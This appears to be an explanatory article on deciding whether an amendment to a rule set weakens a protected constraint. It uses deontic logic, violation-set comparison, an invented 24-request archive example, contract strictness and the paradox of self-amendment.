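# Deciding Whether a Rule Change Weakens a Protected Constraint

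## Background: rules, revisions and what a checker must answer

Legislatures amend statutes, companies rewrite policies, and administrators edit the access rules of computer systems. Some of these sets of rules contain a constraint that its makers intended to survive revision, such as an entrenched clause in a constitution or an archive's ban on disclosing sealed records. When someone proposes a revision, a person or a program must check whether the new rules still forbid everything the constraint forbade. The methods for doing so come from deontic logic, which deals with obligation, prohibition and permission; temporal logic, which deals with statements about the order of events; and formal policy analysis, a part of computer security that treats access rules as mathematical objects.

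A *norm* is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, possibly under a condition. A *rule set* consists of the norms in force and any priorities among them. The *protected constraint* is the norm, or group of norms, that a revision must not weaken. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines a *revision* as the replacement of one set of norms by another, so both a one-word deletion and a complete rewrite count as revisions.

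### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Obligation behaves much like necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this analogy to the tenth century in Islamic thought and to some time before the fourteenth in Europe. Modern symbolic deontic logic owes most to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In *Deontic Logic* (1951), he first had to decide what sort of thing people call obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and he chose acts.

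Take obligation as the starting notion and write O*p* for "*p* is obligatory". The other notions then need only the word "not" (¬) and the word "and" (∧):

- *p* is forbidden when not-*p* is obligatory: O¬*p*.
- *p* is permitted when not-*p* is not obligatory: ¬O¬*p*.
- *p* is optional when neither *p* nor not-*p* is obligatory: ¬O*p* ∧ ¬O¬*p*.

An archive that forbids disclosure thus obliges everyone not to disclose the record, while one that permits disclosure merely imposes no such obligation. One could also start from permission and call *p* obligatory when not-*p* is not permitted. Von Wright's 1951 paper defined one notion through the other this way, and in the later *Deontic Logics* he made the same link an axiom.

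Under these definitions, every act is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional, provided that obligations never conflict, but in actual rule books they do conflict. If one norm orders staff to hand over any file that a court requests, and another forbids them to disclose sealed files, then handing over a sealed file that a court requests is both obligatory and forbidden. This is why a rule set has to include priorities. Obligation also differs from necessity, because whatever is necessary is the case, whereas people break obligations. The checker therefore has to look at the rules, since a year without leaks is no evidence that a ban is still in force, and a leak is no evidence that anyone repealed it.

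Permission is more ambiguous. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, separate negative permission, where a code contains no obligation to the contrary, from positive permission, where the code expressly grants something. Deontic logicians long worked with only the negative kind, as Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) note in a survey also called *Deontic Logic*. A checker that determines what a rule set forbids can mostly do the same, treating whatever the rules do not forbid as allowed. Express permissions matter when they conflict with a prohibition. If a rule set prohibits disclosing sealed records, adding "auditors may disclose sealed records" frees auditors to do so only if permissions override prohibitions. Computer access policies specify in advance how to resolve such conflicts. Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility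 of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, describe the usual settings, which are a default decision to permit or deny requests that no rule covers, and a conflict strategy that gives priority to denials, to permissions, or to the first applicable rule in the list.

### Conditions, definitions and facts

Most norms apply only under some condition. Makinson and van der Torre write such a *conditional norm* as a pair (*a*, *x*), read "given *a*, *x* is obligatory". The archive's ban becomes the pair (the record is sealed, nobody discloses it). The left side takes the facts of a situation as input, and the right side gives the obligations in force as output. They chose pairs over ordinary formulas because a norm can be respected or broken but, unlike a statement, is neither true nor false.

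Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, illustrates the practical side of this choice with a norm against killing. If the norm is written as a true statement, "nobody kills", it contradicts the facts as soon as somebody does, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. If the norm is written as a pair, a killing doesn't contradict it, and it still yields the obligation not to kill.

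Dell'Anna and colleagues also include a deadline and a sanction in their conditional norms. One of their examples requires cars on a certain road to stay below 15 km/h at all times, with a 10,000-euro fine for violations. They point out that cutting the fine to 5 euros would lead more drivers to speed. But exactly the same journeys would count as violations, so if "weaker" means "forbids less", the comparison ignores penalties, and an authority that cares about them has to compare them separately.

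A *constitutive rule* specifies what counts as what, without itself requiring or forbidding anything. Broersen and colleagues give the example "cars count as vehicles", within an institution that deals with traffic. Legal definitions are also constitutive rules. A definition can determine what a prohibition covers, so anyone who can amend the definition can change what is prohibited.

Background facts are separate from the rules, and amendments don't change them. They determine which situations can arise. If contractors have no physical means of opening the strongroom, a rule about contractors who open it never applies, and a checker that isn't given this fact may report a loophole that nobody can use.

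### What the checker receives and returns

The checker receives four things:

- the old rule set;
- the new rule set;
- the definitions that belong to each, with the background facts;
- the protected constraint.

The checker reports whether the new rules still forbid everything that the protected constraint forbade under the old ones. If they do not, it also returns a *counterexample*, which is a situation or course of events that the old rules forbid and the new rules allow.

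The checker needs both complete rule sets because norms interact. An editor can delete the ban on disclosing sealed records without weakening anything if another norm in the new set forbids disclosing any record. Conversely, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoCedar* that access rules can each look reasonable and still combine to permit something that no author intended. The checker also needs the protected constraint as a separate input because most relaxations are harmless. Without it, the checker would flag longer opening hours for the reading room just as it would flag access to the sealed records.

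Software for access rules already performs a similar task. Administrators use the Cedar language to write rules for who may do what to which resource. *Cedar* (2024) describes a tool that compares an edited set of policies with the original. The tool builds a logical formula that has a solution only if one set allows some request that the other refuses. It then runs a solver on the formula and turns any solution into a concrete request on which the two sets differ. *AutoCedar* builds on the same method to check policies that a language model has drafted. Its check runs in one direction, testing whether every request that one policy permits is also permitted by another. This check covers every request that the vocabulary can express, whereas ordinary testing tries a finite list and can miss a bad request.

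Anyone can verify a counterexample by reading both rule sets against the single request it consists of, without trusting the checker. If the checker finds no weakening, that result can't be verified this way, so confidence in it depends on the checker and its inputs.

The check cannot detect some errors in its own inputs. The running example in *AutoCedar* is a musician who shares an album with her band through a web app. A careless vocabulary gives each user a label such as "band member", which lets a member of any band download her tracks. A better one links each track to an album, each album to a band, and each band to its members. Once someone approves the careless version, every later comparison relies on it, so none reveals the mistake. *AutoCedar* therefore has a reviewer, either a person or another model, examine each piece of the vocabulary before any policy is written.

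Comparing the wording of two rules is not a reliable way to tell which is weaker, because a longer text can forbid less. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) describe a musician whose cloud storage policy bars everyone from fetching any file. To publish one album, she rewrites the denial to exclude that album's songs and lyrics. The new denial is several lines longer but blocks fewer requests. Readers also see changes where there are none. In the same work, 41 software engineers and graduate students compared two policies that differed in wording but allowed exactly the same requests. Only 18 recognised that the rewrite had added no access, and only 16 that it had removed none.

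### An archive with 24 requests

A small invented case makes the comparison concrete. An archive receives requests, and four features describe each one:

- the person's role: staff, auditor or contractor;
- whether the record names a patient;
- whether the registrar has marked the record;
- the action: disclose the record or read it.

That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible requests. The protected constraint is the norm "no one may disclose a sealed record", and the archive's rules define "sealed" as "names a patient". The original rules do not mention the registrar's mark. The constraint therefore forbids six requests, because staff, auditors and contractors may not disclose a record that names a patient, whether it is marked or unmarked. No other norm is in force and the archive permits requests by default, so it allows the remaining 18.

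All 24 combinations can occur, because the registrar may mark any record. If it were a background fact that the registrar marked only records that name patients, the six requests about marked records without a patient could not occur, and a checker would have 18 requests to consider.

Four amendments are on the table. Each replaces the original rules by itself.

| Amendment | What the new rules provide | Requests forbidden |
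|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor exemption | No one except an auditor may disclose a sealed record. | 4 |
| 2. Registrar's mark | No one may disclose a sealed record; "sealed" now means "names a patient and bears the registrar's mark". | 3 |
| 3. Staff only | No member of staff may disclose a sealed record. | 2 |
| 4. Contractor swap | No one except a contractor may disclose a sealed record, and no member of staff may read a record that names a patient. | 6, but not the same 6 |

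Describing rules by the requests they allow or forbid is standard in access control research. Masoumzadeh and colleagues treat each full combination of conditions as one possible situation and define a policy's meaning as the set of situations in which it permits access. Two differently worded policies therefore have the same meaning if they permit access in the same situations. They illustrate this with a pair of abstract policies. A concrete version could have a first policy with two rules, one admitting students outside exam week and the other admitting teachers outside exam week. The second policy would have three rules, which admit students, admit teachers, and deny everyone during exam week, with the denial taking precedence. Both policies admit the same people on the same days.

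### Entailment and decidability

*Entailment* is the relation in which one set of statements or norms guarantees another. A set of statements entails another statement if there is no situation in which they are all true and it is false. For example, "every record in this room names a patient" entails "every marked record in this room names a patient". Norms are neither true nor false, so deontic logicians need a different test. Broersen and colleagues describe the mainstream approach, which is to reason about statements of the form "according to these rules, John ought to leave the room", since these can be true or false.

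For simple prohibitions like the archive's, one prohibition entails another if it forbids every request that the other forbids. "No one may disclose a sealed record" entails "no contractor may disclose a sealed record", but the second does not entail the first. The checker must then determine whether the new rules entail the old constraint, with "sealed" keeping its old meaning in the constraint. Obligations with conditions and exceptions are harder to compare, partly because logicians disagree about which obligations follow from which.

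A question is *decidable* if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. The archive's question is decidable because a clerk can list all 24 requests and look up each one under the old and new rules. The constraint has survived if no request has gone from forbidden to allowed. The same method works for any finite list, but each added yes-or-no condition doubles the list's length, and thirty such conditions give more than a billion situations.

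The method fails when the list is infinite, which is common. File names in cloud storage can be of any length, so the musician's policy governs infinitely many requests, and a rule about what must eventually happen concerns histories that never end. A checker can still succeed if it reasons about whole patterns of requests at once. Vatsa and colleagues do this for cloud storage by turning each policy into a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. Whether this kind of reasoning is possible depends on the language used to write the norms.

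## What it means for one rule set to be weaker than another

The clerk who checks the archive's 24 requests compares the requests that the old rules forbid with those that the new rules forbid. Dell'Anna and colleagues make the same comparison for rules about conduct over time, such as speed limits, but they compare paths instead of single requests. A path is one possible course of events, represented as a sequence of states that starts from a fixed initial state and moves only by steps that can happen. The *violation set* of a rule set, which they write as Viol(*M*, *N*), contains every path on which somebody breaks at least one of its norms. Here *N* is the rule set and *M* is a model of what can happen, including the background facts. Changing those facts can change how the same two rule sets compare.

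Comparing the violation sets of an old and a new rule set has four possible results:

| Violation sets | Result |
|---|---|
| The new set is a proper part of the old one. | The new rules are weaker (a *relaxation*). |
| The old set is a proper part of the new one. | The new rules are stronger (a *strengthening*). |
| The two sets are identical. | The rules are equivalent. |
| Each set contains a path that the other lacks. | The rules are incomparable. |

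New rules are at least as strong as the old ones if they are stronger or equivalent. Dell'Anna and colleagues group equivalent and incomparable revisions together as "regular alterations". This is enough for their purpose of adjusting the rules of a running system, such as a road network, until it performs well. A checker has to distinguish the two, because an incomparable revision always allows something the old rules forbade and an equivalent one never does.

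### Why counting violations is not enough

In the archive, a path is a single request. Amendments 1, 2 and 3 forbid four, three and two of the original six requests and nothing else, so all three are weaker than the original. Amendment 4 also forbids six requests. It keeps the four bans on disclosure by staff and auditors, but replaces the two bans on disclosure by contractors with two new bans on reading by staff. The two rule sets are therefore incomparable. A contractor disclosing a marked record that names a patient is a counterexample, because the original forbids this request and Amendment 4 does not.

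The number of forbidden requests can rise while the constraint fails. This would happen if the archive barred everyone from reading anything, and barred everyone except contractors from disclosing sealed records. The archive would then forbid 16 requests instead of six, but contractors could still disclose every sealed record.

Counting forbidden requests also misranks the amendments against each other. Amendment 1 forbids four requests and amendment 2 forbids three, but amendment 1 isn't stronger, because it lets auditors disclose marked patient records, which amendment 2 forbids. Amendment 3 is weaker than amendment 1, because amendment 1 forbids both requests that amendment 3 forbids and two more.

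Weighting each violation, for instance by its penalty, would still let enough minor violations equal a serious one. In an example from *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, by Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, a typical robbery earns six months in prison and a typical murder 25 years, so adding up the sentences makes one murder equivalent to 50 robberies. The paper instead ranks norms by severity and allows some pairs to stay unranked. Situation A is then preferable to situation B if A complies with some norm that B breaks, and that norm is more severe than every norm that only A breaks. In the paper's coastguard example, leaving a restricted area unwatched is worse than revealing the position of a drone. An authority choosing between incomparable revisions could use such a ranking, but the ranking would not make amendment 4 at least as strong as the original.

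### Changing one part of a norm

For a single norm there is often a shortcut. Dell'Anna and colleagues write a conditional norm in four parts: the condition that brings it into force, the content that it requires or forbids, the deadline that ends it, and the sanction. They then take the 15 km/h limit and change one part at a time:

| Part | Original | Revised | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The car is on the road. | The car is on the road and traffic is heavy. | Relaxation |
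| Content | Driving above 15 km/h is forbidden. | Driving above 20 km/h is forbidden. | Relaxation |
| Deadline | The limit never lapses. | The limit lapses halfway along the road. | Relaxation |
| Sanction | 10,000 euros | 5 euros | Same violation set |

The test compares formulas, and one formula is *stricter* than another if it is true in fewer cases. A stricter condition relaxes a norm because the norm comes into force less often. Stricter content relaxes a prohibition, since a ban on speeds above 20 covers fewer speeds than a ban on speeds above 15. But stricter content strengthens an obligation because the requirement is harder to meet. For example, Dell'Anna and colleagues strengthen an obligation to stay below 50 km/h by changing it to an obligation to travel by scooter, assuming that no scooter exceeds 50 km/h.

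Under their deadline rule, a less strict deadline relaxes a norm because it arrives in more states and so ends the norm sooner. They write the original limit's deadline as ⊤, which is slightly confusing because logicians normally use ⊤ for a formula that is true in every state, and such a deadline would end the limit at once. They explain that they mean "always", so the original limit never lapses, and changing its deadline to a point halfway along the road therefore relaxes it.

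The shortcut works only if all the changes strengthen the norm or all of them weaken it. Suppose a council lowers the limit to 10 km/h but applies it only in heavy traffic. A car doing 12 in heavy traffic used to comply and now breaks the rule, while a car doing 18 on a quiet road used to break it and now complies. The lower limit alone would strengthen the norm and the traffic condition alone would weaken it. Together they make the new norm incomparable with the old one, and we can see this only by comparing the violation sets.

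The test can also raise a false alarm. Exempting contractors from a ban on disclosing strongroom files makes the condition stricter, but if contractors cannot get into the strongroom, the exemption removes no possible violation. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) note in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* that the weakened norms in their worked example prohibit no more courses of events than the original, so they may prohibit exactly as many. Similarly, a change towards strengthening guarantees that the new norm is at least as strong as the original, though it may not be stronger.

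The violation set of a norm set is the union of its norms' violation sets. If an editor relaxes some norms and leaves the others alone, this union can only shrink or stay the same. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz define the relaxation of a norm set norm by norm in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, and describe relaxing a norm as a "soft" way of disabling it. But if an editor relaxes one norm and strengthens another, the only way to tell whether the whole set is weaker is to compare the unions before and after the change.

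Taking the union of what each norm forbids assumes that no norm changes what another forbids. When later norms make exceptions to earlier prohibitions, as in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), adding a norm can make the whole set forbid less.

### Which way a deadline works

The deadline rule is right for prohibitions but backwards for many obligations. The 2018 paper refers readers to earlier work for the formal definition of a violation. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) define violations for norms that are already in force. An agent violates a prohibition by bringing about the forbidden state before the deadline, and violates an obligation if the deadline arrives before the required state does.

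Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, express these definitions as positions on a *trace*, which is one complete course of events written as a sequence of states:

- A trace violates a prohibition if the condition holds at some position *i*, the forbidden content holds at *i* or a later position *j*, and the deadline does not occur in between.
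- A trace violates an obligation if the condition holds at some position *i*, the deadline occurs at *i* or a later position *j*, and the required content holds nowhere from *i* to *j*.

Replacing the deadline *d* with a less strict one, *d*′, relaxes the prohibition. The new deadline occurs whenever *d* does and at some other times as well. Any trace that violates the new prohibition has a stretch with no *d*′ in it. That stretch has no *d* in it either, so the trace also violates the old prohibition.

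A trace violates the old obligation if the deadline *d* occurs before anyone does what the norm requires. Since *d*′ occurs whenever *d* does, that trace also violates the new obligation. All the old violations remain and there may be more, so the same change to the deadline strengthens the obligation.

The two rows below illustrate the contrast. In both, the archive changes the deadline from closing time on Friday to closing time on any day.

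| Norm | What happens | Deadline: Friday's closing | Deadline: any day's closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a record arrives, no one may disclose it until the deadline. | It arrives on Monday and a clerk discloses it on Wednesday. | Violation | No violation |
| A reader who borrows a record must return it by the deadline. | She borrows it on Monday and returns it on Wednesday. | No violation | Violation |

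Obligations to maintain a state behave like prohibitions. If the strongroom must stay locked until Friday, anyone who unlocks it before then breaks the rule immediately. An earlier deadline relaxes the rule because the door has to stay locked for less time. The obligation in the 2018 paper is also of this kind, because drivers must stay below 50 km/h until they leave the road. Dell'Anna and colleagues correctly strengthen it by extending it to a point one kilometre beyond the road.

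The formal definition of an obligation doesn't capture this duty, though. Under the 2014 definition, a driver satisfies the obligation by dropping below 50 once before leaving the road, and may then go as fast as she likes. To capture the intended meaning, the rule must prohibit driving at 50 or more. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) divides rules similarly, using prohibitions for what must never happen, such as emptying the apple orchard, and obligations for goals that someone must achieve. According to the paper, the division is not fundamental, since negating the content turns one form into the other.

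In an example from the 2014 paper, the two forms happen to be equivalent. Cars on a ring road may not exceed 60 mph between positions 1 and 3, and the model records their speed once, at position 2. Alechina and colleagues write this limit both as a prohibition on 70 or 80 mph at position 2 and as an obligation to be at position 2 at 60 mph before reaching position 3. The same paths violate both, though a car breaks the prohibition at position 2 and the obligation only at position 3. The equivalence depends on the model recording only one speed at position 2. If it recorded two, a car that did 60 and then 80 there would violate the prohibition but satisfy the obligation.

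The 2022 paper gives the part-by-part test only for prohibitions, where the deadline rule is correct. Dell'Anna and colleagues expect the test to extend easily to obligations because the two forms are duals. It probably does, provided the deadline rule is reversed for obligations to achieve something.

The two papers' definitions also differ slightly, even for prohibitions. In the 2021 paper, a deadline ends a prohibition only if it falls strictly between the triggering state and the forbidden one, whereas in the 2022 paper it also counts if it falls in either of those states. One of the weakened norms in the 2022 paper has the condition *a* and the deadline "*e* or *a*". Under the 2022 definition, this norm lapses in the state that triggers it, so nobody can violate it, but under the 2021 definition it still forbids the prohibited state immediately after *a*. Anyone comparing two versions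 of a rule has to settle on one definition first, because switching to software that uses the other could look like a change to the rule.

### Fines and enforcement

In the speed-limit example, the road is 10 km long and its designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. At the current limit of 15 km/h, the trip takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the limit exceed the designer's maximum. Raising the limit to 20 km/h would relax the norm and cut the trip to 30 minutes. Cutting the fine to 5 euros would also speed up traffic, because more drivers would decide that the time saved was worth the fine, but they would still be violating the limit.

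A more drastic change in enforcement is to switch from preventing violations to punishing them. Dell'Anna and colleagues contrast sanctions with *regimentation*, which makes violations impossible. A speed limiter in every car would regiment the speed limit. If the road authority replaced the limiters with fines, the violation set would stay the same, but drivers could now choose the paths in it. Comparing violation sets would show no weakening, although compliance with the limit would no longer be guaranteed.

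Some formal languages make the penalty part of the rule. *Themulus* (Aranda García, Cambronero and colleagues, 2020) presents a language for contracts with time limits. Its reparation operator attaches a second clause to a first, and a party breaches the combination only by violating both. If "pay the fine" is a reparation in this sense, a driver who speeds and then pays has not breached the contract. Reducing the fine from 10,000 euros to 5 then weakens the contract, because a driver who speeds and pays 5 euros breaches the old version but not the new one. Anyone comparing two versions therefore has to decide first whether paying makes up for the violation or is only a penalty for it.

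### The protected constraint and the rest of the rules

A checker can test whether the new rules, *N*′, still forbid everything that the protected constraint, *C*, forbade. If Viol(*M*, *C*) is contained in Viol(*M*, *N*′), they do, and so they preserve the constraint. A checker can also test whether the new rules forbid everything that the old rules, *N*, forbade. If Viol(*M*, *N*) is contained in Viol(*M*, *N*′), they do, and so they relax nothing.

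Suppose the archive had a second norm, alongside the ban on disclosing sealed records, that forbids contractors to read unmarked records. This norm forbids two more requests, so the old rules forbid eight. A revision deletes the second norm and keeps the ban. The new rules still forbid all six disclosures, so the constraint is intact. But the new rules as a whole are weaker than the old ones, because a contractor may now read an unmarked record that names no patient, which the old rules forbade.

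If the revision also barred staff from reading unmarked records, the old and new rules would be incomparable, but the constraint would still be intact. Showing that the whole rule set is now weaker than the old one, or incomparable to it, therefore doesn't prove that the revision weakened the constraint.

Comparing the whole rule sets is the safer check when nobody has written down what is protected, but it also blocks more changes because it rejects every relaxation, however trivial. If the constraint is one of the old norms and no other norm overrides it, a revision that relaxes nothing must also preserve the constraint. If another norm does override it, for example by allowing disclosure under a court order, the check should protect only what the constraint forbade in practice. Otherwise, it would reject a revision that merely copied the existing exception.

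Both checks also require the protected constraint to be a norm, but people sometimes want to protect outcomes. Avoiding collisions is a goal of traffic rules, but as Dell'Anna and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper, no driver fully controls whether a collision happens, so it cannot serve as a norm. In their highway simulations, they labelled each journey good or bad based on its emissions and travel time, then tested how well a norm on speed or safety distance separated the two groups. The original norms classified about 54% of journeys correctly on average, while norms that their software had altered classified about 78% correctly. A strong speed limit is therefore an imperfect stand-in for low emissions, and showing that the limit has not become weaker would not show that the outcome is protected.

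### Contracts: weaker for whom?

A violation set records that somebody broke a norm, but not who. This omission matters in a two-party contract, because one side's right usually depends on the other side's duty. In *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems*, Pace and Schapachnik (2012) read the clause "John is permitted to withdraw cash" as a constraint on the bank, which must not refuse or obstruct him. A checker that considers only what the rules forbid would treat the permission as no more than the absence of a prohibition on John.

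The bank breaches this permission whenever it gives John no way to withdraw, even if he never tries. A single path can't reveal this breach because it includes only what John did, not what he could have done. Pace and Schapachnik therefore model each party as an automaton that specifies which actions the party can take in each state. They check the states for missing opportunities and the steps between them for broken obligations.

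By their definition, one contract is stricter than another *for a given party* if, however the two parties behave, whenever that party is incapable of breaching the first contract, it is also incapable of breaching the second. "Incapable" means that no state or step the system can reach involves a breach by that party. A contract is stricter overall if it is stricter for both parties.

As a result, checking whether a right has been weakened requires examining the duties of the party that must honor it. Suppose an archive's contract with a patient permits her to collect a copy of her file, and a revision deletes that clause. The two contracts are equally strict for the patient, because she can't breach a permission she holds. The new contract is more lenient for the archive, because it no longer has to hand over a copy. A checker that compared only the patient's obligations would report no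 change, although she has lost a right.

Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues (2016) develop the theory further in *Contract Automata*, using an airline as an example. A passenger may bring one piece of hand luggage and must show her boarding pass and her identity card. The airline has to offer at least one way of boarding that lets her both bring the bag and show the pass. If it doesn't, it breaches the permission, even if the passenger has no bag. The airline also can't satisfy the permission by letting her bring the bag only if she does something the contract forbids, because an option counts only if she can take it while meeting all her obligations.

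They prove that when an action requires both parties, an obligation on one party is stricter than a permission for the other. Suppose that handing over cash takes both John and the bank. If the bank is obliged to do it, every step the bank takes part in from that point must include the handover, so John has the opportunity that a permission would give him. Replacing the bank's obligation with a permission for John therefore relaxes the contract. Deleting the obligation without replacing it also removes John's assurance of that opportunity.

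If violations don't record who was at fault, an obligation on the bank to take part in the handover is equivalent to an obligation on John to take part in it, because a missing handover violates both. The checker would then not detect a revision that moved the entire duty from the bank to John. It can distinguish the two obligations if each violation names the guilty party.

*Themulus* adds time limits and compares contracts in two ways, this time for all the parties together. In the first, one contract is below another if any system that can breach the lower contract can also breach the higher one. The second applies the same test to fulfilment instead of breach. A contract is fulfilled once nothing remains to be done, so one that repeats forever may never be breached or fulfilled. Aranda García and colleagues prove that two contracts equivalent under one comparison are also equivalent under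 the other.

One of their examples shows that replacing a clause with one that is harder to breach can cause a longer contract to be broken sooner. Nobody can breach an instruction to wait three minutes, but an airline can breach a five-minute permission for a passenger to do something. The wait is therefore the more lenient clause on its own. But when another clause follows, it takes effect three minutes after the wait begins, whereas an unused permission can delay it until the fifth minute. If nobody can satisfy that next clause, a contract that begins with the wait is broken after three minutes, while one that begins with the permission may still be intact. Someone who approves a long contract clause by clause can therefore miss a change in the contract as a whole, at least where the clauses run in sequence.

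### Which version to compare with

A rule set may go through dozens of revisions, but the checker can often use just the latest earlier version as the baseline. If version 2 forbids everything that version 1 forbids, and version 3 forbids everything that version 2 forbids, then version 3 forbids everything that version 1 forbids. Relations with this property are called *transitive*. Containment between sets is transitive, as are the strictness relations of Azzopardi and colleagues and both comparisons in *Themulus*.

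The two baselines still give different results when one revision strengthens the rules and a later one undoes it. Suppose the archive bans the reading of sealed records one year and allows it again the next. The second revision weakens the rules compared with the latest version, but not compared with the original. Using the latest version as the baseline locks in every strengthening, while using the original sets a fixed minimum. Either policy can be sensible, but the archive has to choose one.

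Comparing each revision with the latest version is unsafe if the checker tolerates small losses. If it accepts any revision that permits at most one previously forbidden request, six accepted revisions can permit all six disclosures that the archive forbids. A percentage limit has the same problem, because if each revision may lose a tenth of what the previous version forbade, seven revisions can leave less than half of the original prohibitions. The checker has to measure losses against the original so that the tolerance limits the total loss.

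A change of vocabulary also breaks the chain. Suppose the archive creates a new role, volunteer, which raises the number of possible requests from 24 to 32. The latest version contains no requests from volunteers, so a checker that considers only the old 24 will accept a revision that lets volunteers disclose sealed records. The original constraint allowed "no one" to disclose them, which includes volunteers. Checking it properly requires the original wording, the original definitions and a translation of each new request into the old terms. Someone has to decide what the old rules would have meant for a volunteer, and if a different person decides at each revision, small shifts in meaning can accumulate.

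Changed facts have a similar effect. Suppose contractors cannot enter the strongroom, and the archive drops them from the ban on disclosing strongroom files. The revision passes because it legalizes no possible course of events. Later the archive gives contractors keys. The next revision doesn't change the ban, so it also passes when compared with the version before it. Only a comparison with the original ban, under the new facts, shows that contractors can now disclose files the original would have protected. The two passing comparisons don't combine because transitivity holds only within a single model of what can happen, and giving contractors keys changed the model.

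### When the protecting clause can itself be amended

So far the trustees of the archive have only tried to revise its ordinary rules. Suppose its charter also contains a clause that no revision may weaken the ban on disclosing sealed records. The trustees first repeal that clause. All six disclosures remain forbidden, so the repeal passes a check of the ban. The trustees then exempt auditors from the ban, which the charter no longer prevents.

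The checker can detect the repeal of the protecting clause if it examines histories of amendments. The ban on disclosure governs requests, but the protecting clause governs revisions to the rules, so a violation of the clause is a history of amendments. A history in which the trustees exempt auditors is a violation before the repeal but not after it. The repeal is therefore a relaxation when the rule sets are compared over such histories, and the protected constraint should include the protecting clause as well as the ban.

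The remaining question is whether the trustees could validly change the protecting clause by the charter's own procedure. The Danish jurist Alf Ross raised this question about constitutions in 1969. An amendment clause might make an amendment valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it within seven years. If the states follow this procedure to adopt a new clause with a different condition, the new clause owes its validity to the old one but also contradicts it, since each sets out the only way to make a valid amendment. Ross concluded that an amendment clause cannot lawfully authorise its own amendment.

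Peter Suber wrote a book-length reply, *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*. Ross had answered his own puzzle by supposing that there is a further rule behind the written clause. Suber calls this rule an "invisible, immutable amendment clause". In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, he objects to the assumption that produced the puzzle. Ross treats legal change as logical inference, with the old clause as a premise and the new clause as the conclusion, and the conclusion of a valid inference can't contradict its premises. Suber regards this as only one model of legal change, and perhaps the least faithful to what happens. In his alternative, a new amendment clause becomes law because people accept it as law, so nobody has to derive it from the old one.

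The dispute is about whether an amendment is valid, and a checker can measure strength without settling it. Repealing the protecting clause is a relaxation whether or not the trustees had the power to repeal it. But the two positions suggest different safeguards. An archive can imitate Ross's immutable clause by keeping the checker and its copy of the original constraint where the trustees cannot edit them. If Suber is right, this works only as long as the people who run the archive treat the checker's result as binding.

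Locking the text of the protecting clause may also leave a way around it. Suber's *Introduction to Part Two* distinguishes direct self-amendment, in which an amendment clause applies to its own text, from indirect self-amendment. At the archive, an indirect method might be to change the rules on who counts as a trustee. If the charter requires a unanimous vote of the trustees to change the protecting clause, but allows an ordinary vote to reduce the board from nine people to one, that ordinary vote would leave the clause's wording unchanged but let a single person repeal it.

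## Entailment between sets of obligations

The usual definition of entailment relies on truth, so it doesn't cover norms, yet people draw conclusions from norms all the time. Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, describes an exam with six questions and three instructions. Candidates must answer exactly three questions, must not answer both 3 and 5, and must answer at least one even-numbered question. The examiner could delete the third instruction without weakening the rules, because the first two entail it. A candidate who leaves out 3 or 5 can answer at most two of the three odd-numbered questions, so at least one of her three answers must be to an even-numbered question.

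The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described this puzzle, now called *Jørgensen's dilemma*, in the 1930s. *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma* (Karpov, 2013) quotes a 1938 passage in which Jørgensen observes that only sentences that can be true or false are supposed to serve as premises and conclusions, but that commands evidently do follow from other commands.

One answer is the mainstream approach mentioned earlier, which reasons about reports of norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same sentence can serve as a norm or a report. An official can use "You may park here for one hour" to grant permission, and a passer-by can use it to report an existing permission, but only the passer-by's report is true or false.

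Another answer defines validity by compliance instead of truth. Vranas calls an inference between commands *obedience-valid* if anyone who obeys all the premises necessarily obeys the conclusion. Equivalently, anyone who violates the conclusion violates at least one premise. Checking entailment in this sense therefore means comparing violation sets, as in the previous section.

The definition depends on what counts as obeying a conditional command. Vranas counts anyone who doesn't violate the command as obeying it, even if it never applies to them. On this definition, "if it rains, close the window" entails "if it rains and thunders, close the window". People's intuitions about this inference conflict. It fails if obeying means doing what the command requires, because someone who closes the window in rain without thunder has obeyed the first command but had no chance to obey the second. A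 checker should use non-violation, since nobody can break the second command without also breaking the first.

Under Vranas's own definition of validity, every reason that supports the premises must also support the conclusion. He distinguishes two versions of this definition and proves each equivalent to a variant of obedience-validity. A checker comparing two drafts can ignore reasons, because it has to determine what the drafts forbid, not whether anyone has good reason to comply.

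### Standard deontic logic

The best-known logic for reports of obligation is *standard deontic logic* (SDL). Broersen and colleagues consider the name a misnomer because researchers no longer treat SDL as the standard, but it is still the usual starting point. It uses *possible worlds*, or complete ways things could be. Each world has at least one *ideal* alternative, where people meet all the obligations that hold in the first. O*p* ("*p* is obligatory") is true in a world if *p* holds in all its ideal alternatives. An act is permitted if it occurs in at least one of them and forbidden if it occurs in none.

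SDL adds two axioms and one rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- **K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- **D:** O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
- **Necessitation:** if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

If *p* logically implies *q*, then *p* → *q* is a theorem, so necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*) and K then gives O*p* → O*q*. Whatever logically follows from the content of an obligation is therefore obligatory too. Logicians call this rule RM, or *weakening*, and it is useful for comparing norms.

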